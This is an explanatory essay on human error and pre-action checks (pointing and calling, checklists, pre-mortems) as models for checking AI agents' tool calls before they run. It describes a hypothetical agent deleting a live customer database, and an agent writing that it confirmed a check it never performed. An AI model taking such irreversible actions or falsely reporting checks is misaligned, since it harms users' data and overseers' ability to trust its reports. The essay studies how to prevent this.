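# Pre-mortems, checklists and point-and-call practices as models for agent deliberation

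## Human error, checks before action, and AI agents

A pre-action check is any step, by a person or a machine, that tests an intended action before it takes effect. Dangerous trades rely on many such checks. Japanese train drivers point at a signal and say its state aloud before they move. Airline crews run through a list before take-off, and surgical teams stop before the first cut to confirm the patient and the operation. In a nuclear plant, a second worker may check the position of a valve without knowing what the first worker found. Some project teams hold a pre-mortem, in which they assume their plan has already failed and explain why.

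Engineers who build AI agents have a related problem. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a database, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent's wrong step can immediately change files, accounts or public messages. Some of the older practices may help prevent such errors, but people devised them for human minds, which tire and wander, and for organisations with ranks, habits and blame. How well each practice carries over to agents depends on which errors it catches and why.

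### Four ways to go wrong

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who became interested in error in the early 1970s after a mistake with a teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the story. Reason was about to put tea leaves in the pot when his cat howled for food, so he opened a tin and spooned cat food into the teapot. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits, his mind was probably on something else, and he mixed part of one routine into the other.

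Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activity that misses its goal for some reason other than chance. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris, for example, has not made an error. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) separates failures of execution, where the plan was sound but the action did not go as intended, from failures of planning.

A slip is an action that goes wrong through inattention, such as putting cat food in the teapot. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting why one walked into a room or leaving out a step. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly, such as driving without a wrong turn to a terminal the airline stopped using last year. A violation is knowingly breaking a rule, such as speeding because one is late for work. Strictly speaking, a violation is not an error, since the person means to do it, but checks still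 have to deal with it.

The distinctions matter because different kinds of error need different remedies. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, illustrates them with real accidents. In one, an experienced tanker driver had almost finished loading flammable liquid when a telephone rang. He ignored it for about five minutes, closed the valves, went to answer, then came back and drove away with the hose still attached, releasing about a tonne of the liquid. More training would have done little to prevent this, because slips and lapses happen to people who know a job so well that it no longer needs their attention. The Health and Safety Executive says training cannot eliminate these errors and recommends better design.

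Mistakes are harder for the person making them to notice. In another of the regulator's cases, an operator knew that a tank took about half an hour to fill, but nobody had told him that the pipe into it was now wider. When the high-level alarms correctly went off, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed.

People usually commit violations because they want to get the work done. In a study of Dutch railways that the regulator cites, 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules. According to Darby, Reason thought people cut corners because the benefit is immediate and the harm is remote from most people's experience. Reason doubted that tougher punishment would change much and preferred procedures that describe the quickest workable way to do the job.

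The regulator warns that some errors could be either a slip or a mistake. For a language model, the terms can describe only whether it got a step wrong in a correct plan or carried out a wrong plan correctly. They don't imply the wandering attention that explains slips in people.

### What a check does

The effect of a check comes down to one line of arithmetic:

errors that get through = errors made × share the check misses

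Without a check, every error goes uncaught. The Health and Safety Executive describes a chemist who transposed two figures while calculating quantities for a reaction. Nobody had the job of checking the calculation, the reaction ran with only 70% of the base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant.

Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions a week and gets 20 of them wrong. A colleague checks each label against the prescription before it goes out and misses a quarter of the errors, so 20 × 0.25 = 5 reach patients. The pharmacy can lower that figure by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. The US Department of Energy (2009) handbook on human performance describes a similar two-part strategy of reducing human error and managing the controls that stand between an error and its consequences. A second colleague who also misses a quarter of the errors would bring the 5 down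 to 1.25, but only if the two have no tendency to overlook the same errors, which is known as dependence.

A single share doesn't show which kinds of error the check misses. Suppose that 12 of the 20 errors are slips and lapses, such as a hand reaching for the neighbouring box, and 8 are mistakes, where the pharmacist believes in the wrong dose. Comparing labels usually catches a wrong box but often misses a wrong belief, so the check misses 1 of the 12 and 4 of the 8. If the pharmacy halves its slips and lapses, the number of errors that reach patients falls only from 5 to 4.5. If it instead finds a way to miss only 2 of the 8 mistakes, the number falls to 3. A practice that works very well against one kind of error can therefore be nearly useless where most errors are of another kind.

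Checks also take time and produce false alarms. If the comparison takes 20 seconds, it adds about five and a half hours of work a week. If the colleague also wrongly stops 5% of the 980 correct prescriptions, there are 49 false alarms beside 15 genuine catches, so roughly three in four stops are unnecessary. The Health and Safety Executive lists both frequent false alarms and equipment that seems slow to respond among the design features that increase violations. A stricter check can therefore let more errors through than a lenient one. If the staff come to expect false alarms and wave through half of the genuine errors the check flags, it catches 7.5 errors instead of 15, and 12.5 reach patients.

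### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle followed by Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt. The model often begins its output with reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call, and a single user request may take hundreds of tool calls.

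The model never accesses the file or database directly. It produces a request that the harness carries out, so a program, another model or a person can refuse the request before it runs. The model can also check the action in the text it writes before the request, or by making an extra read-only call.

The other feature is that the model gets its information about the current job from the prompt. If no instruction or tool call has identified the server on the other end of a connection, the model can only guess from its training. The prompt also has a maximum length. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that may omit details from early in the job.

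*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a way to check shell commands before they run. A small program that doesn't use a model checked 9,930 commands for broken syntax, nonexistent programs and unsupported options. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, and it took under three milliseconds for a typical command. Without the check for unsupported options, it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the invalid commands.

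Four-fifths of the commands in that test were invalid because Althoubi had deliberately corrupted valid ones, and an agent at work presumably produces a much smaller share. If 20 commands in 1,000 were invalid, a check with the same rates would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 98 valid commands. A false alarm does little harm here because the agent can try again. A command with a bad option also does little harm, since it usually returns an error message and the agent can correct it on the next round.

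The damaging errors are those Althoubi calls silent failures, where an action takes effect in the wrong place without any signal. Some agents edit files by line number, and when Althoubi shifted a file by one line between reading and editing, such edits corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that had to quote the surrounding text exactly failed visibly instead. Althoubi acknowledges that a checker of this type tests only whether a command can run as written, so it cannot catch a well-formed command that is the wrong one.

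### Actions that nobody can undo

The formula counts errors but not the harm each one does. For an agent, that harm depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others have an exact inverse, as deleting a file reverses creating it. A third class has no inverse but allows compensation, as when someone sends a correction to an email or cancels a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup, are those for which compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. *POLAR* (2026), a study of risky tool calls, uses a similar test in one of its prompts, under which an action is irreversible if it "cannot be undone or compensated after execution".

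Zhai and colleagues add that a better model does not help once the action has happened. The action's effects on the world often can't be reversed, even though the prompt text can always be restored to an earlier state.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances, not just on whether the command is "delete" or "create". Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue in *Can You Undo It?* that exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, an actor who already has the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change in the meantime. The same deletion may therefore be reversible on one server but not on another. Even a successful restoration can do damage. In their file tests, restoring the saved copy erased edits that someone else had made since.

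Their attempt to label 536 real tools on a five-step scale suggests that reversibility is hard to judge. One of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and the final ratings matched the draft labels on 75 of 148 tools. The reviewer chose a more cautious class for most of the others. The review was not independent and is weak evidence of which labels are right, but it does show that ratings depend heavily on what the rater assumes about backups and access.

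Asking a person before every action that might be hard to undo can also lead to frequent interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed the logs of 1,209 harmless agent runs, they found that their gate would have stopped to ask for approval 1,904 times, or about one and a half times per run. No person was answering the requests, so the count cannot show how soon an approver would start clicking yes without reading.

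### One deletion, and five views of how to prevent it

Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete the test database and build a fresh one. This is routine, since a test database holds made-up records that nobody needs. The live database, which holds customers' real orders, has the same structure and almost the same name. Earlier that day, someone pointed the connection settings at the live server to look into a complaint and forgot to change them back. The model's reasoning is two lines long: the user wants the test database deleted, and the connection is ready. The command is valid and the account has permission, so the harness runs it and the output reports success. The agent has deleted the customers' orders, and it builds the new database in their place. This case is invented, but agents have deleted real data.

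Small changes to the story turn it into each kind of error. If an earlier output showed the server's name and the agent sent the command there anyway, the failure resembles a slip. If the agent planned to confirm the server but omitted that step, it looks like a lapse. If the agent took the folder name "test" as evidence about which server it was connected to, it is a mistake. If the standing instructions forbade deletion without approval, it is a violation. Whether the deletion can be undone depends on the backup. A copy from midnight brings back everything except today's orders, if someone can find it and has the right to restore it.

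There are five broad views on what should have happened before the command ran. The first is that the agent should have queried the server for its name and stated the answer next to the name it expected. The second is that it should have gone through a short checklist, perhaps only the server, the database and the date of the last backup. The third is that it should have imagined that customers could not see their orders an hour later, and explained how that came about. The fourth is that the agent's own check can't be trusted, so a second checker should have seen the command and the server, but not the agent's reasoning, and been able to refuse. The fifth is that such rituals are themselves unreliable, because an agent can write "confirmed: this is the test database" without having queried anything, much as people have long ticked off checklist items without checking them.

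## The case for pointing and calling

An agent that queries a server for its name before deleting a database does much the same thing as a Japanese train driver who points at a signal and calls out what it shows. The drivers' practice is called pointing and calling (*shisa kanko* in Japanese). It takes a few seconds, requires no equipment, and is mainly meant to prevent slips.

A train driver about to leave a station looks at the departure signal, points at it with an outstretched arm and calls out what it is and what it shows, for example "departure signal, clear", before touching the controls. Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, describe the same order for meters, lamps and buttons. When a speed limit starts in 500 metres, the driver points at the sign and says "Limit 65 Distance 500", according to an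 article from EMBS, a biomedical engineering society. On departure, the driver also points at the timetable and calls out the scheduled time to the second.

Japan's labour ministry (MHLW) teaches a version with an extra step. In *ＫＹＴの手法*, its guide to training workers to predict hazards, the worker names the item while pointing at it, then raises the hand to the ear and pauses to consider whether the item is as it should be. If it is, the worker swings the hand down towards the item and says "yoshi", meaning "good". The pause separates reading a signal from judging it. This matters because a driver could correctly call out a red signal and still set off.

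The same guide describes teams pointing at a slogan and chanting it together, but the ministry says this exercise builds solidarity and has a different purpose from the individual check. A chant can build solidarity even if nobody looks at anything, whereas the individual check depends on the worker looking. EMBS points out that, unlike with a silent check, a supervisor can see whether a worker has made the individual check and correct one who has not.

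### From steam locomotives to New York

The practice began with calling alone. According to *Pointing and Calling*, a history by Nishiue, a former train crew member, the engineer and an assistant on steam locomotives called out the names and states of signals to prevent misunderstandings. Crew manuals included this "calling and response" from the 1910s, and pointing was added from the late 1920s. In 1970 Japanese National Railways, the state operator, first required its staff to point when they called out signals. Factories, construction sites, energy companies and logistics firms later adopted the method, partly because it costs little to introduce.

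In the early version, an assistant listened and could object if the engineer misread a signal. A driver alone in a cab has no one to object, so the modern version relies on people noticing their own errors.

Nishiue recalls thinking, as a trainee conductor, that the gestures were for show and copying them without much thought. Soon after starting to work alone, Nishiue skipped the call for the departure time and signalled the train to leave a minute early. The driver noticed and did not move. On a single-track line, leaving early could have caused a collision. Nishiue took this as a lesson in the value of the call. Making the call might well have prevented the error, but in this case a second person caught it.

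New York's subway uses a version that relies mainly on pointing. Since 1996, conductors have had to point at a black-and-white striped board opposite their window before they open the doors. The rule followed several incidents in which doors opened inside a tunnel. The board stands at the middle of the platform, so a conductor who can see it knows that the whole train is at the platform. The design is clever because a conductor in the wrong place cannot point at the board without pretending to see it. Nishiue reports that the practice has noticeably reduced errors in New York, but gives no figures.

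### The button-pressing experiment

The usual evidence for the method is a laboratory experiment that Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute ran in 1994. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*, published the work. They based it on a 1965 study by Kiyomiya and colleagues, which Shinohara and colleagues describe. Participants in that study saw one of five visual stimuli at a time, in random order, and had to respond to each. Before responding, they either pointed and called, only pointed, only called or did nothing. The institute's experiment compared the same four conditions and counted wrong button presses:

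| Before pressing the button | Wrong presses per 100 | Share of errors that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | 100% |
| Calling only | 1.0 | 42% |
| Pointing only | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 | 16% |

Pointing and calling together left about one-sixth of the errors. If the two parts worked independently, calling would leave 42% of the errors and pointing would leave 32% of those, or about 13% overall. That is 0.32 wrong presses per 100, close to the observed 0.38. Each part therefore seems to add something the other lacks, so a railway that drops one probably loses some of the benefit.

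The precision of these figures is hard to judge because the labour ministry and EMBS both repeat them without saying how many people took part or how many times each person pressed a button. At such low error rates, a few presses could account for the gap between 0.38 and 0.75. However, Kiyomiya and colleagues also found significantly fewer errors with pointing and calling in 1965.

Haga and colleagues ran a second experiment on errors triggered by an improper visual signal. An example would be a train driver who starts moving because the signal for the next track has changed. According to Shinohara and colleagues, pointing and calling significantly reduced these errors as well.

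In both a button task and train driving, a person sees a signal, has to choose the matching action, and may act before taking the signal in properly. But in a button task the stimulus appears directly in front of the participant and requires a response, while a driver has to find the signal among everything else outside the cab. A participant makes the gesture for one session, while a driver repeats it for years, until it may become a habit that needs little attention. Working drivers also presumably misread far fewer than 2 signals in 100, and the errors that remain may be of a kind that the gesture does not prevent. The experiment is good evidence that pointing and calling reduces hasty wrong responses, but not that it would cut railway accidents to a sixth.

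### Why it might work

Haga, one of the researchers behind the 1996 paper, collected four explanations of why pointing and calling might work in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (2007). Pointing may direct attention to the item. Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles may make the check more reliable than using the eyes alone. Moving and speaking may keep the worker alert. The gesture also puts a delay between seeing and responding, which may prevent a hasty wrong action. Haga wrote that only the delay had some experimental support, from the response times in the 1996 experiment, and set out to test whether pointing directs the eyes.

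Twenty students wore a device that recorded their gaze while they watched a screen with seven boxes in a row. A triangle or a square appeared for three-quarters of a second in a box to the left or right of the middle one, and then another figure appeared in the middle box. The students had to click a mouse if the two figures matched. Ten students pointed at every figure, and ten made no unnecessary movements. Haga forbade both groups to speak.

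Students who pointed moved their gaze to the first figure in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others. Their gaze also stayed there longer (0.45 seconds against 0.37) and landed closer to the figure when it fell short. Pointing did not improve the answers, since the two groups were right in 97% and 98% of trials, but Haga had deliberately chosen a task that people could do without looking carefully.

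The last trial was a harder test. Without warning, the first figure was a triangle with a gap at its tip, and Haga asked afterwards whether the students had noticed. Three of the ten who pointed had noticed, as had two of the ten who did not point. Haga had predicted a larger difference. The groups were too small to rule out a real benefit, but seven of the ten students who pointed at the figure missed a visible gap. Calling might not have helped them either, because a call tests only the property it names. The students needed to know only whether the figure was a triangle or a square, so "triangle" would have been a correct call with or without the gap.

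The same limit applies in hospitals. Japanese health workers customarily point at drugs and prescriptions when preparing medication, believing that this prevents errors, as Mitobe and Higuchi (2016) note in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*. When two drugs have similar names, the worker has to notice the few letters that differ, and a call helps only if it includes them.

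Calling may also help people remember what a signal requires of them. Shinohara and colleagues gave 20 participants pairs of digits and asked them to make a yes-or-no judgement under one of three rules. A cue just before the digits told them which rule to use. In some sessions the rule stayed the same, and in others it could change from one trial to the next. When the rule changed, participants who pointed at the cue and called it out responded faster. Shinohara and colleagues concluded that the gesture makes it easier to retrieve the right rule from memory, as a driver must do when a signal's colour stands for a particular speed.

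That experiment supports pointing and calling less strongly than it might appear to. The gesture did not make answers more accurate, although participants got 2.5% of them wrong, which left some room to improve. The gesture also affected how long participants took to prepare, so their faster responses do not prove that they finished each trial sooner. However, they did not rate the task as more mentally demanding when they had to point and call, so the gesture did not seem to get in the way.

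Takahashi and Haga, in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, tested memory more directly. They note that a plant worker can point and call when reading an instruction, when facing the equipment and after operating it. Earlier railway experiments offer little evidence about the first, because a driver responds to a signal that is still in view. In their experiment, 16 students had four seconds to memorise an instruction containing a machine's name, model number and four-digit setting. They either pointed at the instruction and read it aloud or looked at it silently. After a distracting task of one or 30 seconds, they had to find the machine among 16 with the same name but different model numbers, and type in the setting.

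Pointing and calling reduced errors overall, but the entire reduction was in the settings. Students who had said the number aloud were better at recalling it. They were no better at choosing the right machine, and some felt that the gesture had interfered with their memory. Choosing the wrong machine from several almost identical ones is the error most like deleting the live database instead of the test one. However, the students pointed only at the instruction. Pointing at the machine and reading out its label before operating it would have been closer to querying the server.

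The claim that the gesture raises alertness has the weakest support. The EMBS article reports changes in blood flow in the brains of five people in a driving simulator. Frontal lobe blood flow rose more when they both pointed and called at traffic lights than when they only pointed, only called or read silently. But moving an arm and speaking involve brain activity anyway, and the researchers did not measure errors. In a second test, people who only imagined the gesture had a similar rise in the frontal lobe but a smaller one in the area that handles vision. Kishi (2015), in *脳血流及び運転行動解析に基づいた指差し呼称による安全確認がドライバに与える影響に関する研究*, a master's thesis from the same line of research, says that researchers have no settled way to analyse blood flow and that the effect on safe driving still needs testing.

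In the button experiment, pointing and calling together did better than either alone, which fits the idea that using several senses makes the check more reliable. But doing both probably takes longer than doing one, so the extra time could explain some of the gain. Later experiments have not clearly separated the effect of using several senses from the effect of the delay.

### When there is too little time or too much to check

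A check that works by slowing people down may fail when they are in a hurry. Kajita tested this in two experiments in an Osaka University thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*. In the first, participants compared items under time pressure, and those who pointed and called still made fewer errors. Kajita warns that the task partly involved searching for items, which pointing may have made easier.

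The second experiment split the gesture into pointing, calling and looking (turning the face properly towards the text). Without time pressure, participants became faster with practice but skipped none of the three parts. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling until the end but began to skip the looking later in the task. Kajita suggests that they found looking a nuisance and may have skipped it deliberately to save time.

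The participants dropped the part that gave them information about the world and kept the parts that a supervisor can see and hear. The gesture still seemed to prevent errors under time pressure, so its benefit does not disappear immediately. But to anyone watching, they would still have appeared to be pointing and calling, so the method's visibility is a less reliable guarantee than EMBS suggests.

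Shinohara and colleagues describe a related problem in Japanese industry. When workers have to point and call at many signals, the practice takes more time, adds to fatigue and may cause errors through time pressure. The researchers recommend it for habitual actions in which accuracy matters more than speed, such as checking that the doors and windows are locked before leaving home. It may do harm in work that demands fast reactions.

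Some evidence on how pointing and calling affects fatigue comes from a real workplace. Sudo and Kiyohara (2020), in *Correlation between “Pointing and Calling” method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, studied 30 workers at a drug factory in Fukushima. The workers point and call when adding ingredients to a tank, reading the temperature or stirring speed, and checking that nobody is in the way of a heavy lid. They worked as usual for ten days and then, after a five-day gap, pointed and called three times as much for another ten days. On a scale from 0 to 100, mental fatigue rose by 3.9 points, eye fatigue by 2.9 and arm fatigue by 2.4.

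These are small increases for three times as many gestures, and the study had no comparison group, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused them. Sudo and Kiyohara still advise factories to manage the total number of items workers point at. They say many workplaces tend to keep adding items, and suggest dropping a less important one whenever a new one is added.

### What happens in real workplaces

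Sudo and Kiyohara also counted errors and found none in either period, but this is almost no evidence about whether the extra gestures helped. The factory normally reports roughly 17 events a year (one or two accidents, five or six incidents and about ten near misses). In ten working days, it would expect fewer than one. Even if the extra gestures had halved errors, the factory would need about 47 events in the first period to have a good chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. That would take almost three years, followed by another three years with the extra gestures.

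According to Sudo and Kiyohara, their test of the method's effectiveness was the first on a real production line, and all earlier ones had used screens or simulated work. No study since then seems to have compared accident rates with and without pointing and calling, though that evidence would matter most. Such a comparison would also be difficult to interpret, because railways that use the gesture rely on other protections too. For example, one of the calls that Nishiue learned as a trainee confirms that the automatic train stop, which can prevent some of the same accidents, is working.

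Other workplace evidence concerns people's beliefs or behavior rather than their error rates. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012), in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, developed software that lets train crews try out each claimed benefit of the method. Crews were more convinced that the method works after the training, but the researchers did not measure whether they made fewer errors. Support for the method also does not guarantee that people use it. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, found that workers at an Osaka building site did not use the gesture in any of 70 tasks that required it.

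Pointing and calling is unlikely to catch some errors, even when a driver always does it properly. One kind is what Reason calls a mistake. A driver who is wrong about what a signal means will call out its colour correctly and then do the wrong thing. Catching that may take a second person. The railway institute has studied second checkers separately, in Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*.

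Drivers can also forget that there is anything to check. *Research on the Prevention of Prospective Memory Errors in Train Drivers* (Sato, 2023) describes ten years of speeding cases at one Japanese railway operator. About 70% of them happened in slow zones, such as temporary ones set up for track work or bad weather, and in about 70% of those slow-zone cases the driver forgot to do something they had intended to do. Forgetting in slow zones therefore played a part in roughly half of all the cases.

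Sato explains how this can happen to a careful driver. While the train stands at a station, the driver remembers the temporary limit ahead, but has to leave the station, accelerate and watch the signals before slowing down. By the time the train reaches the slow zone, the driver may be following the usual routine for that stretch of line. Sato cites a laboratory study in which people who had to wait five seconds before carrying out an intention forgot it about a quarter of the time.

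Pointing and calling helps only if the driver remembers to do it. Some drivers put a sticker or a note beside the relevant station on their timetable, and some trains play a warning as they approach a slow zone, but Sato notes that a driver who is thinking about something else can miss either. Sato proposes *sakidori kanko*, or calling in advance, which draws partly on the "commentary driving" used on British railways. TESS's *SAKIDORI*, a leaflet for training software based on the technique, also warns that however carefully people point and call, they are still at risk if they forget to make the check at all.

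## The case for checklists, and how a good one is designed

A driver who forgets that a slow zone lies ahead won't point at the sign. A written checklist addresses this kind of lapse by listing the steps, so that nobody has to remember them. Advocates of checklists argue that even skilled people leave out steps they know well, especially when they are rushed, interrupted or frightened, and that reading a short list at the right moment brings those steps back to mind.

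Suppose a pilot has 20 routine steps to complete before each take-off and forgets any given step only once in 200 flights. Even with a memory that good, the pilot misses a step about once every ten flights (20 × 0.005 = 0.1). At four flights a day, that is one missed step every two or three days. If reading a checklist catches nine in ten of these omissions, the interval grows to about 25 days.

### A bomber with locked controls

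On 30 October 1935 the Model 299, Boeing's prototype for a four-engined bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed to about 300 feet, stalled and crashed. Two of the five men aboard died of their injuries. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), the investigating officers found that a lock inside the aircraft was still holding the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. They ruled out structural failure and engine trouble.

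The lock held the elevator in a slightly raised position, which the pilot would hardly have noticed on the runway. The elevator's force grew with the square of the speed, so it would have increased by about 80% as the aircraft accelerated from 74 miles an hour at take-off to 100. The nose kept rising until the wings stalled. Pushing the control column forward raised the nose further, because it moved small tabs on the elevator. The investigators thought it improbable that any pilot in this position would discover the lock in time, so the check had to happen before take-off.

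According to an account published by the Air Force Historical Foundation, evidently written by the co-pilot, Donald Putt, neither pilot had released the lock. The account adds that the Model 299's lock was easy to miss because it was internal. Earlier aircraft had used a piece of wood with a red streamer to hold the controls still, which reminded anyone walking past to remove it.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), the pilot, Ployer Hill, was an experienced test pilot but was flying this aircraft for the first time. The common account of an expert who forgot a routine step is therefore only partly right. Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot, knew the aircraft far better and was sitting behind the two pilots to advise them, but nothing prompted him to use that knowledge in time. When he realised what was wrong, he tried to release the lock but could not reach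 it.

Critics already thought the bomber was too big to handle, but the Army Air Corps concluded that the problem was the limits of human memory. Its staff wrote checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. Similar practices already existed. A US Army rule of 1911 had the pilot and a mechanic inspect the aircraft separately before each flight, and a British squadron's 1918 notes on flying the Bristol Fighter look much like a modern checklist. But crews usually had to learn such instructions by heart, and the Royal Air Force still expected this in 1937. After the crash, American crews increasingly had a list to read in the cockpit.

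Air & Space Forces Magazine says the crash "almost unquestionably" saved thousands of lives by making checklists standard. That is plausible, but the magazine doesn't compare accident rates, and aircraft, training and airfields also improved over the same decades.

### Reading first or doing first

Much of the modern vocabulary of checklists comes from *The Checklist Manifesto*, by the surgeon Atul Gawande. He learned how Boeing designs its lists from Daniel Boorman, a flight deck designer there. According to Shortform's *1-Page Summary* of the book, Boorman first chooses when people will use the list, then chooses between two types of list.

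With a read-do list, people carry out each item as they read it. With a do-confirm list, they do the job from memory, then stop and check the list to confirm they have done everything. In notes on *The Checklist Manifesto*, Grossi says that do-confirm works best where people need freedom in how they work, and read-do works best in an emergency or where the order of steps is critical.

For a crew setting up an aircraft for the third time that day, do-confirm is quick and gives them two chances to get each step right, first from memory and then from the list. Its weakness is that a pilot who wrongly believes a switch is on may confirm it without looking. In an emergency, a doctor may remember too little for do-confirm to help, because stress makes recall harder and a particular crisis may come up only a few times in a career. A read-do list supplies the steps in order, though it is slower,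 and an interrupted reader can lose their place.

Some emergencies leave no time to find a list, so pilots memorise the first few steps. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Feldman, Barshi and colleagues, 2017), a NASA bibliography, includes an experiment by Au (2005) that tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots from a major US airline on such steps. The pilots made errors in identifying what had failed, choosing the right checklist and carrying out the steps. A written list would help with the last of these but would do little about the first two, which arise before anyone starts reading.

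### Simulated emergencies in the operating room

The cleanest test of a read-do list comes from surgery. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its emergencies with a set of checklists and the other half from memory. Because each team worked both ways, any difference in performance could not simply reflect better teams having the lists.

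Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* describes the lists as cards that give actions, drugs and doses, with a section headed "Have we considered?" Three physicians scored whether the teams carried out the critical steps for each emergency, and senior staff settled disagreements. The steps totaled 47, according to HealthExec's *OR checklists improve adherence to evidence-based guidelines*.

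Teams missed 23% of the steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the cards, and every team did better with the cards. At those rates, a team in an emergency with ten critical steps would miss two or three without the cards and usually none or one with them. After adjusting for the hospital, the type of emergency, learning and fatigue, Arriaga and colleagues estimated that teams with the cards missed 28% as many steps as teams without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 42%.

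The cards probably did more than remind people of steps. Hoffman mentions teams without cards that took more than ten minutes to speed up a slow heart with electrical pacing because they had chosen a setting too low to work. They had remembered to pace the heart but did not have the right setting. In Reason's terms this looks more like a mistake than a lapse, and a card can correct it if it gives the right setting.

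The result is strong, but it concerns steps completed in a simulation, where no patient's life was at risk. Stand-ins played the surgeons because few surgeons volunteered. The teams knew when they had the cards, which may have affected how hard they tried. Gawande and Boorman, who co-authored the trial, also had a stake in the method. *Crisis checklists for the operating room* describes how their group developed the cards through literature review, expert consultation and simulation, but an ordinary hospital may write its own with much less care.

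Other simulations found similar benefits. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one in intensive care, where checklists raised the number of key items that staff completed from 7 to 9, and one on a surgical ward, where a similar aid cut the share of critical steps that staff missed from 33% to 10%.

The main exception is a randomised trial in primary care, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, in which staff handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. Checklists had no significant effect on the care they gave. Staff used the adrenaline auto-injector, a spring-loaded pen for severe allergic reactions, incorrectly in 76% of instances, and many teams struggled to ventilate a patient with a bag and mask. A checklist can remind someone to give adrenaline, but it won't help much if that person has never learned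 to use the pen. The researchers also note that earlier trials relied on volunteers in simulated rooms, who may use a list more willingly than ordinary staff at work.

### Where to stop and what to include

A checklist needs a pause point, a fixed moment when work stops until people have finished the check. Grossi's example is the moment before a surgeon makes the first cut. The best pause point comes after the last change that could make the answers wrong and before the irreversible step. For the Model 299, this was at the end of the runway, just before takeoff. If a crew checked the controls an hour earlier and somebody then locked them again, the check would not catch it.

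Pilots can also forget the whole checklist if they have to decide for themselves when to take it out. Tying the pause point to an event that always happens, such as lining up for take-off, makes this less likely.

People tend to take shortcuts with long checklists. Hooks reports in *The Checklist Manifesto*, a post about the same book, that Boorman advised keeping only the "killer items", the steps that are most dangerous to skip but that people sometimes skip anyway. Starting the engines is essential, but it doesn't belong on the list because no crew forgets it, since the aircraft would not move. Tidying away a map doesn't belong either, because although a crew might often forget it, this rarely hurts anyone.

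Gawande's team applied this thinking to its own surgical checklist. Grossi notes that the team removed fire-prevention checks, such as whether the oxygen lines were sealed, because too many items would make the list a burden. A fire in an operating room can kill a patient, but the team was betting that surgical staff would do the checks on a shorter list more carefully.

Stimpunks, summarising the book's advice, says each pause point should have fewer than ten items. The whole job can have more. A certified aircraft's checklists must cover everything from starting the engines to shutting them down, as well as emergencies, so designers split the items between several pauses.

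Some evidence suggests that brevity helps people follow procedures. Feldman and colleagues include a study by Antonsen, Almklov and Fenstad (2008) of a successful safety programme that kept its procedures few and simple. But Antonsen, Almklov and Fenstad gave more credit to involving workers in introducing the procedures, so shortening a list may not be enough on its own.

### How to word an item and its answer

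Boorman, as quoted by Hooks, advises using simple, exact language that is familiar in the trade. The list should ideally fit on one page, avoid clutter and unnecessary colours, and use both capitals and small letters, because mixed case is easier to read than capitals alone.

Two pilots often run a checklist by challenge and response. One reads out "flaps", and the other looks at the flap indicator and replies. The reader keeps their place in the list, which leaves the other pilot's hands and eyes free for the controls. Both hear the answer, so the reader can object if it is wrong.

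The reply to a checklist item should give the actual value, such as "flaps fifteen", instead of "set" or "checked". A pilot can say "set" without looking, and the person reading the checklist can't tell. "Fifteen" is harder to say without looking, and the person reading the checklist can compare it with the planned setting. Japanese train drivers call out what a signal shows for the same reason. But if the correct answer is fifteen on every flight, saying it may become as automatic as saying "set".

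A checklist item should ask about the state of the aircraft, and people should answer it by observation. Investigators considered three explanations for the Model 299's locked elevator: nobody tried to release the lock, the pilot pressed the release handle only part of the way, or he pressed it fully and the mechanism failed. Asking "did you press the handle?" would have caught only the first. Having someone watch the elevator while the pilot moved the controls would have caught all three.

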